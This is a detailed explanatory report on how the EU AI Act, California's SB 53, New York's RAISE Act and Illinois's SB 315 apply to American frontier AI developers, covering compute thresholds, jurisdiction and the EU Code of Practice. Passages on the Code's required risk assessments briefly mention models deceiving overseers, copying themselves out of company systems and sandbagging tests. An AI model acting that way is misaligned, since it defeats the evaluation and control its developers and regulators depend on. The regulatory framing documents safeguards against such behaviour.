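# EU and US state rules for frontier AI: which ones bind American developers

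## The laws that claim authority over American AI developers

Most companies that build the most capable AI models are American, but Congress has passed no general law on the safety of those models. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe since August 2025, and California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. All four laws cover American developers on paper, but how firmly each one binds them is less clear. This matters to a dispute in Washington, because if Congress overrode the state laws, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, might be the only authority left with enforceable rules for frontier AI.

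### Frontier models and their makers

A frontier model is among the most capable general-purpose AI models. "General-purpose" means that one model can write, translate, program and answer questions, and that other companies can build their own products on it. According to the European Commission's published answers on the AI Act, a model becomes an AI system once someone adds components such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on GPT models. The rules discussed here apply mainly to the companies that make the models.

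Most lawmakers distinguish frontier models from ordinary ones by the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A developer can estimate the total before training starts but can't test a model's abilities until it exists. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, expects developers to make that estimate before any large training run, according to a legal summary of its guidelines published on Mondaq. The EU's threshold for its strictest tier is 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York set theirs at 10^26, ten times higher.

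Training at that scale takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, data centres to house them and investors willing to pay for both. The United States has more of all three than any other country. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American companies, and the first four have their headquarters in California. Better-known developers elsewhere include DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France.

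Members of Congress have introduced bills on frontier AI, but they disagree about what a national law should require and whether it should override state laws. Meanwhile, states have passed their own laws, and two governors pointed to the lack of a federal one. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, reports that when Gavin Newsom signed the bill, he defended California's role in shaping policy beyond its borders, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". Kathy Hochul of New York said the federal government "lags behind", in remarks Andrews quoted in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

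### The four laws

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It bans some uses of AI, regulates others as high-risk, and sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. A provider is the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, wherever that company is based. Every GPAI provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, with some relief for open-source releases. Providers of GPAI models with systemic risk, the top tier, must also assess and reduce the large-scale harms their models could cause.

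The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code) describes how a provider can meet those duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission and the member states confirmed it as an "adequate voluntary tool", according to the official announcement in PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). Signatories can expect a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. A company that refuses to sign is still bound by the Act and must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

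California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, which also have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, a written account of how they assess and limit severe risks.

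Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and agreed changes with the legislature. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act into line with California's SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill on the New York State Senate's website repeats California's definitions almost word for word, including the test for a catastrophic risk, which is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Unlike California, New York gave supervision to an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, and it will charge large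 frontier developers for the cost.

Illinois's SB 315 also requires audits, beginning in 2028. California and New York require large developers to explain how they use outside evaluators, but not to hire any.

### When each law begins to bind

| Date | Jurisdiction | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | EU | The AI Act enters into force, with no duties yet for GPAI providers |
| 2 August 2025 | EU | Duties begin for providers of GPAI models |
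| 29 September 2025 | California | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | California | SB 53 takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | The Commission can enforce the GPAI duties and impose fines |
| 1 January 2027 | New York | The RAISE Act takes effect |
| 2 August 2027 | EU | Deadline for GPAI models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2028 | Illinois | SB 315's audit requirement begins |

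The first three EU dates match the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the New York date matches the note on the codified statute, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

The EU duties took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. A provider that released a new model in Europe in September 2025 without the required documentation was already breaking the law, but the Commission could not yet fine it. Simmons & Simmons's *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* traces the gap to Article 113, which gives different parts of the Act different starting dates. The gap closed on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's press release for that day, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), announced that the AI Office could now enforce the GPAI rules.

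Under the current wording of *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers of GPAI models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Until then, if a company sells two models in Europe, one released in spring 2025 and one that autumn, the Act's duties apply only to the newer one.

In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), does not change when the rules for GPAI models start to apply.

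### How an EU law reaches a company in San Francisco

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models apply to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Article 2, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *EU AI Act*, includes those in a "third country", the EU's term for a non-member. Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and a free release can count. The AI Office's examples, as summarised on Mondaq, include a software library, a direct download and an API, the interface through which other companies' software calls a model. A developer that never offers a model in the EU is generally outside the GPAI chapter.

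Much of EU product law applies to goods sold in the EU, wherever they are made. An American manufacturer that sells medical devices in Germany must meet European rules for those devices, even if its factory is in the United States. Because the regulator then has no one nearby to deal with, the EU usually relies on an authorised representative, a person or company in the Union that accepts a written mandate to act for the foreign firm. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, finds the same arrangement in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and in the Digital Services Act.

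Article 54 requires GPAI model providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there before placing a model on the EU market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other obligations, and keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years. The AI Office can question the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it. A representative that has reason to believe the provider is breaking the rules must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. Providers of freely licensed open-source models don't need a representative unless the model falls into the systemic-risk tier.

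The representative makes a foreign company easier to supervise but does not make a fine easier to collect, because the Commission fines the provider itself and American courts do not usually enforce another government's penalties. Collecting would be difficult if the company had no assets in Europe, though the largest American developers have European subsidiaries. Under Article 93, the Commission can also request, without going through an American court, that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, and a provider that ignores the request risks a fine. For a company that wants European customers, access to the market is probably a stronger reason to comply than the threat of a fine.

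The American states have a simpler claim over companies on their own territory. New York's law can also apply to companies based elsewhere. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in the state, and a chatbot with users in Manhattan would seem to meet that condition.

### What "binding" means

Here, a rule legally binds a developer if it covers that developer and a public authority can penalise a breach. A company's promise does not meet this test. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, distinguishes the AI Act on this basis, since the EU chose binding rules while regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations.

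The leading developers first published safety frameworks by choice, as the California legislature acknowledged in the findings that open the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. The legislature added that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. A company could then rewrite its framework, or depart from it, without any penalty specific to AI. Since January 2026, a large frontier developer in California has had to publish a framework and comply with it. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It also violates the law if it makes a materially false statement about its compliance, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations.

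The developer still writes the framework. SB 53 lists the subjects it must address, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, but lets the developer choose them, so a cautious company may end up with stricter legal obligations than a careless one.

Legal force also says little about how much a law changes a company's behaviour. Five questions bring that out:

- Is the developer covered? The answer turns on the computation behind its models and, for the heavier state duties, on its revenue. Under the AI Act it also turns on whether the company has placed the model on the EU market.
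- What must it do? A duty to describe a safety practice is much lighter than a duty to adopt one. It also makes a difference whether the duty covers internal use, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company, before release or without it.
- What does a violation cost? A cap of a fixed number of dollars weighs little on a company with billions in revenue, while a cap set as a share of worldwide turnover grows with the company.
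- Has anyone used the power? Informal contact does not count. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about AI security incidents before disclosing them publicly in July 2026, and officials said they would see whether to follow up "more formally", according to a Reuters account in the Financial Express. A formal step would be a request for information, a Commission demand for documents or answers that carries fines for false or missing replies.
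- Could another law displace it? Federal law can override state law, which American lawyers call preemption. Ceiling preemption bars stricter state rules, and floor preemption removes only weaker ones. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws little more than a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, as PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) notes, but a president cannot repeal a state statute by order. Congress can override one, within constitutional limits. It has no such power over the AI Act, which only the EU can amend.

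## Which developers and models each law covers

The AI Act covers some small companies that no state law covers, because its thresholds are lower than the states' and its general-purpose AI (GPAI) tiers have no revenue test. State laws, however, cover models that a company never offers in Europe.

### General-purpose models in the EU

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a GPAI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can do many different kinds of task competently, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A company could dispute whether its model fits that description, so the Commission added an indicative test in guidelines of July 2025. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

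The European Commission chose this number because developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters, the numerical values a model adjusts as it learns, according to its *General FAQ*. An earlier working paper had proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions.

The test allows exceptions. A very large model that can only transcribe speech may fall outside the definition, while a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can fall inside it if it can do a wide enough range of tasks. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that ignores the 10^23 threshold takes a risk.

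This lower threshold hardly matters for frontier companies, because a model at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is a thousand times above it.

### The systemic-risk tier

Article 51 places a GPAI model in the top tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which means that it can do at least as much as the leading models of its time. Testing for these directly takes time and invites dispute, so the Act presumes a model has them once "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* reproduces this rule from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

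The Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to cumulative training compute. Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, this includes pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text), generating synthetic training data, and fine-tuning (further training to improve or adapt the model). A developer that uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and 4 × 10^24 for later stages has used 1.1 × 10^25 in total and exceeded the threshold.

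The provider must then notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. The two weeks can start before the model exists, because the duty also arises when the provider learns that the model will cross the threshold. If a company commits in March to a training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, its two weeks start in March. It must send the Commission its compute estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

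A provider can contest the presumption in the same notification by arguing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones despite its size. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider that didn't comply while waiting for an answer would have been in breach throughout. Because the model is compared with the most advanced ones, a company whose model only just exceeds 10^25 FLOP has a better argument each time a competitor releases a much more capable model.

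Under Article 51, the Commission may also place a model below the threshold in the top tier, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. It must weigh the criteria in Annex XIII. According to the copy of the annex on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, these include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the computation used, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. They also include the model's reach, and a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access. A small model with many customers could therefore enter the top tier.

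### Companies that modify someone else's model

Under EU rules, a company that adapts another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if it makes a "significant change" to the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission judges this case by case, but it generally presumes a significant change when the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

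If an original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, another company could use up to 10^25 FLOP to modify it before the presumption applied. That amount equals the systemic-risk threshold itself. Outsiders often do not know how much computation the original developer used, so the guidelines also give fixed figures for that case. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* puts them at one third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for an ordinary GPAI model and one third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for one with systemic risk.

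If a company modifies a GPAI model without systemic risk, using more than a third of the compute that trained the original, it needs to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original carried systemic risk, the company takes on all the duties that apply to models with systemic risk, including notifying the European Commission.

The Commission expects the rule to leave the great majority of developers free to build on existing models, and it probably will. But a company could remove the safety training from a powerful open model using a tiny fraction of the original computation, without triggering the presumption. The Commission could still argue that such a change altered the model's systemic risk, although its FAQ describes the one-third threshold as the point at which a modifier becomes a provider.

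### The state thresholds

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, according to the unofficial copy of the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A company is therefore covered from the day it starts a training run that it intends to take past the law's compute threshold.

Compute from the original training run and from any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" counts toward the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results on tasks it attempts. A model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning qualifies because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

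SB 53 has no one-third rule. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that a company modifying another's model does not have to count the compute used to train the original. A company that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP to modify a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 would be using about 42% of the original compute, so in Europe it would become a provider in the systemic-risk tier. In California it would probably stay outside the law, because its own compute is only half the threshold. New York's definition has the same wording, and Davis Wright Tremaine adds that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers there.

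A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates, meaning companies under common control, together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A twenty-person laboratory owned by a technology giant is therefore large, while an independent start-up with an identical model may not be. All revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to AI. A company that first passes $500 million during 2026 takes on the heavier duties in January 2027.

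New York initially defined a frontier model differently, as one that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to the bill text on the New York State Senate website. The bill also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one, if the compute cost more than $5 million. A "large developer" was one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

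The 2026 amendment replaced that spending test with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's original act explicitly covered distilled models, which JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' analyses, identified as one of its differences from SB 53. The amended act no longer mentions distillation.

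The change matters most to start-ups that spend heavily before they earn much. A company that had spent $300 million on training compute and earned $50 million would have been a large developer under the act Hochul signed, but under the amended act it is an ordinary frontier developer with lighter duties. New York kept an exemption for accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models.

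Illinois set the same two thresholds in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls them "materially identical" to those of California and New York.

### What link each state requires

The three states differ more in how they connect a developer to their territory. No clause in SB 53 limits it to models developed or used in California. A company based in Texas with no business in California could argue that California has no authority over it, because the US Constitution limits how far one state can regulate conduct elsewhere. Developers headquartered in San Francisco or Silicon Valley cannot make that argument.

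The amending bill on the New York State Senate website applies New York's requirement of at least a partial presence in the state to the whole article. Training part of a model in a Manhattan office would meet this requirement even if nobody in New York used the model.

In the version that the state Senate first passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a link to Illinois only in its section on disclosure statements. Under that section, a large frontier developer must have a current statement on file with the state before it builds, releases or runs a frontier model even partly in Illinois. The sections on safety frameworks and incident reports have no such condition. Latham & Watkins nevertheless reads the condition as applying throughout the law, and Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* describes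 the bill as applying when any part of the activity takes place in Illinois. The two readings probably have the same effect for a chatbot or API open to the whole country.

### Three cases

Suppose three companies each release a model in spring 2027, when all three state laws are in effect. Except where the table shows otherwise, each company offers its model in every US state and in the EU.

| Model and company | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
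|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP; revenue of $50 million | GPAI model with systemic risk | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP; revenue above $500 million | GPAI model with systemic risk | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP; revenue of $2 billion; not offered in the EU | No GPAI duties for this model | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer |

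The first company's model was trained with three times the EU's compute threshold and less than a third of the states'. The company must notify the Commission and, unless it rebuts the presumption, meet the duties of the top tier, even though its revenue is a tenth of the states' cutoff for a large developer. In the United States, it does not even have to publish the basic transparency report that SB 53 requires of every frontier developer. If it later used 8 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning on the model, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26, and the company would become a frontier developer in all three states, but not a large one.

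All four laws cover the second company. Its model's training compute is fifty times the EU threshold and five times the states' threshold, so the estimate would have to be about five times too high to change which laws apply.

The third company avoids the EU's GPAI duties for this model because the AI Act regulates only models on the EU market, as IAPP notes. If it sells older models in Europe, those stay covered. The European Commission counts even an unreleased model as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service it provides to others. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that doesn't want to be the provider must also clearly exclude use in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in Europe anyway, the second company becomes the provider. None of this affects whether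 the state laws apply.

### How many models and companies are covered

In December 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* described the makers of models with systemic risk as "a handful of companies". Nearly two years later, the computation threshold hasn't changed but training runs have kept growing, so there are almost certainly more of these companies now. A precise count is difficult because most leading developers don't publish how much computation they used, and outsiders have to estimate it from the chips and the training time. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, subject to trade secrets.

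The number of models above 10^26 must be smaller, since all of them also exceed 10^25. Among American companies, the most likely large frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Illinois should provide a firmer answer, because large frontier developers must file disclosure statements there from January 2027 and the state must publish a list of those that have filed. The list will leave out companies that have a frontier model but less than $500 million in revenue.

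### Why computation is becoming a weaker test

Lawmakers chose computation largely because developers can estimate it before training. The Commission's guidelines, as quoted by PPC Land, call this "straightforward". For years the largest training runs also tended to produce the most capable models, so computation was a reasonable way to estimate capability.

Better training methods weaken the link between training compute and ability. Suppose a certain level of ability takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP today and the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year. In two years, a developer could reach that level with 10^25 FLOP. That equals the EU's threshold, which a model must exceed, and is a tenth of California's. Neither presumption would apply, though the model would be as dangerous as its predecessor.

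All four laws count reinforcement learning, so a developer can't hide computation by moving it from pretraining to a later stage. But a FLOP doesn't improve a model equally at every stage. If two developers each use 4 × 10^25 FLOPs for pretraining and one adds 10^25 of reinforcement learning on programming problems, their totals differ by only a quarter, yet the model with the added training may be far better at finding security flaws in software. Neither is a frontier model under state law. Models can also improve after training by working longer on each answer, and none of the thresholds includes computation performed while a model is in use.

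Distillation further separates a model's ability from the computation used to train it, because the smaller model gains ability from computation that someone else did. New York's original cost thresholds were $5 million for a distilled model and $100 million for an ordinary frontier model, which shows how large a saving its drafters had in mind. Recital 111 includes the generation of synthetic data, so the EU total counts the computation used to produce the larger model's answers, but the recital does not mention the computation used to train that model. SB 53 counts computation the developer uses to modify "a preceding foundation model", a phrase that doesn't obviously cover a new model trained from scratch on another's output.

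As ordinary training runs grow, a fixed compute threshold also covers models that are large but unremarkable. The EU can correct both kinds of error, because a provider can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The state laws have neither procedure, so they exclude a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP however capable it is, and cover one trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP even if it has fallen far behind the frontier.

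In the findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53, the California legislature says the high threshold is meant to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledges that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

### Raising, keeping or replacing the EU's number

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. It would do so by delegated act, which the Commission adopts itself but the Parliament or the Council can block. Recital 111 adds that benchmarks and other indicators of capability should supplement the threshold, and that the AI Office should consult scientists, industry and civil society. The Commission has involved its science service, the Joint Research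 Centre, whose pool of experts contributed to the 2025 guidelines. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026.

The argument for raising the EU threshold rests on cases like the $50 million company. The top tier is meant for the most advanced models, which may no longer include one trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 would spare such companies the top-tier duties. It would also match the threshold in the state laws and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, so a developer could use a single calculation for the EU and the US.

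The same efficiency gains can also be used to argue for keeping the threshold. If developers need less computation each year to reach a dangerous ability, a higher threshold would miss more of the models that have it. A company wrongly included can also put its case to the Commission, but one wrongly left out has no reason to come forward.

Replacing computation with tests of ability would measure the right thing, but a developer would not know its duties until training had finished. It would also have an incentive to test carelessly, since a poor result would be in its interest. Annex XIII's measure of reach avoids that incentive, though it indicates little about what a model can do.

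Keeping the low threshold and relying more on rebuttal and designation seems the best of these options, provided the Commission decides quickly. The drawbacks are that small companies must prepare a technical case to escape duties meant for larger ones, and the Commission must find capable small models before they cause harm.

The states will review their definitions on a slower schedule. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, and whether outsiders can check. New York's office will include recommended changes in its annual reports from 2028, and the Illinois emergency management agency will do so from 2029. None of these bodies can change a threshold itself, so any change would require a new state law.

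## What the EU requires of models with systemic risk

A company whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must comply with two articles of the AI Act. Article 53 applies to every provider of a GPAI model, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. Neither specifies how much testing is enough or how many days a company has to report an accident. The Code of Practice covers many of these details, but signing it is voluntary.

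### Duties for every general-purpose model

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, as amended in July 2026, a provider must write technical documentation for its model and keep it up to date. The documentation covers how the company trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and the AI Office and national authorities can ask to see it. It must also include the model's energy consumption. If a signatory to the Code lacks the hardware information to estimate this, it records what is missing, according to the European Commission's FAQ.

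The provider must also give information to companies that build the model into their own products. A bank building a customer-service assistant, for example, needs to know which tasks the model handles badly, and may have its own duties under the Act. The provider can hold back trade secrets.

The third duty is to have a copyright policy. EU law lets authors and publishers reserve their works from text and data mining, and a GPAI provider must identify and respect those reservations. Finally, the provider must publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office. It is the only one of the four documents that Article 53 requires a company to make public.

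Open-source providers don't need to write the technical documentation or the information for other companies unless their model carries systemic risk. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright help with these duties. The transparency chapter (European Commission, *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali*, 2025) leaves the extra documentation for systemic-risk models to the Safety and Security chapter.

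### What Article 55 adds

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because it could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The harm must also be able to spread widely through products that other companies build on the model.

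The European Commission lists four duties for providers of such models:

- They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether the risks come from developing, releasing or using the model.
- They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, they also report to national authorities.
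- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against unauthorised access, theft and leaks.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into ten commitments for signatories.

### The safety framework

A signatory starts by writing a safety framework that covers all its models. The framework must be "state-of-the-art", which the Code's glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what other providers already accept as best practice.

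In its framework, the company sets the points during development at which it will run quick tests, such as each time training compute doubles. It also defines risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability, and explains which safeguards each tier would require. The company must forecast when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. For example, it might estimate a 60% chance of reaching its next tier for cyberattacks within a year, and would have to state its assumptions. It must also disclose in the framework whether governments or other outsiders can influence a decision to go ahead with a model.

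METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). A later version (METR, 2025) marks which passages come from the Code and which from SB 53, so one document can probably serve both laws. METR also reads the Code as requiring the framework to explain how the company will meet the commitments on risk assessment and safeguards.

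A signatory reviews its framework every twelve months after releasing a model, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. In the review, the company assesses whether the framework still suits its models and whether staff followed it. It has to record any departures from the framework, and each update needs a version number and an explanation of what changed.

Signatories also assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company. The Code presumes it is sufficient for a board committee to oversee how the company manages these risks and for an executive who does not run research or products to monitor it. The law firm Latham & Watkins warned that the Code's compliance and audit structures may conflict with those that companies already have. A company can organise itself differently, but it then has to show that its own structure works.

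### Which risks a signatory must assess

Samwald and colleagues name four risks that every signatory must assess, whatever it thinks of its own model:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.** The model could make it easier to obtain or use such weapons, or make an attack or accident more damaging.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down the model, for example because it deceives them or copies itself.
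- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** Someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

A signatory must also look for other systemic risks, listing possible ones under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy and the concentration of power. The company then decides which of the listed risks meet the Act's definition of systemic risk.

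For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. A scenario for cyber offence might describe a criminal group with little technical skill using the model to find a flaw in hospital software and shut down the hospital's computers.

### Testing the model and estimating the risk

To analyse the hospital scenario, the company first gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model, such as records of earlier attacks, the abilities of rival models and interviews with security experts. It then tests whether the model can find and exploit flaws in realistic software. With those results, it works through the steps the criminals would have to take and estimates how likely the attack is and how much harm it would do.

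A company can express its estimate of a risk as a number, a position on a grid of likelihood and severity, or a word such as "moderate". The AI Office may therefore find it hard to compare two companies' estimates of the same risk.

A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Testers must use techniques that draw out the model's full ability, which the Code calls elicitation. They must at least match the skill of the attackers in the scenario, so if those attackers could give the model hacking tools or train it further, the testers should too. They must also reduce the chance that the model recognises a test and deliberately performs badly, which is known as sandbagging.

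The testing team needs access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, as well as enough computing power and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and test methods. If the company's case for release depends on its safeguards, the team must also check that they withstand attempts to break them.

A signatory must complete the full assessment at least once before release, though it doesn't need to repeat earlier work that is still valid. It must continue the lighter tests throughout the model's life and, after release, monitor how people use the model. Possible monitoring methods include user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, and searches of public forums for signs of misuse.

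### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The Code requires each company to write and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, and does not set a maximum level itself. For the four named risks, the criteria must use measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the current model has not reached. For other systemic risks, the company can use another kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

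Suppose a company places a model in its top cyber tier if the model completes at least five of ten simulated attacks on a well-defended network. Its new model completes four. The Code requires a safety margin, so the company can't conclude from that score alone that the model is below the tier. The margin must allow for abilities the tests missed, improvements after testing and safeguards that fail. With a result so close to the threshold, the company would probably have to treat the model as if it had reached the tier.

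If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk. It may have to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market. It then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

This is the strongest promise in the chapter, but it depends on criteria the company wrote itself. The AI Office does not have to approve a model before release. It receives the company's reasons and can challenge them under the Act, so a company with very permissive criteria would at least have to defend them to a regulator.

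### Safeguards and security

Signatories choose their own safety measures. The Code's examples include filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users ask and giving early access only to vetted customers. The measures must suit the way the company distributes the model and withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. For example, a company that lets anyone download a model can't rely on filters that run on its own servers.

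The company writes a security goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out. At a minimum, these include outside groups that have no existing access to the company and are roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The goal must also cover insiders, which the glossary defines to include AI models, because a model might try to copy itself out of the company's systems. The company must add any other attackers it expects, which for a leading American developer would presumably include foreign intelligence services.

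The Code lists specific security measures, such as a register of every stored copy of the model's parameters, encryption, and background checks on staff who could access the parameters. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

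### The Model Report

Before release, the signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. It describes the model, its intended behavior and all test results related to systemic risk. It must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can check whether the scores match what the model did.

The report also explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would make them unacceptable. For example, if a company argues that its model is safe because only vetted users can switch off certain safeguards, it must state in the report that wider access would undermine that argument. The company must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

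The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those required by national security laws that apply to the company. For an American developer, the exception would probably cover results from tests that used classified information. A signatory publishes a summary only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive commercial details from it.

The report is due by the time of release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days later, provided that the company sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the reasons for releasing the model.

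### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

Signatories must also have outside experts evaluate the model. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk they test, and they can't be financially dependent on the company or under its control. The company must give them the same kind of access, time and resources as its own testers get, and it needs their permission to store or analyse their test data. The company includes their available reports in its Model Report, but the evaluators control the publication of their findings.

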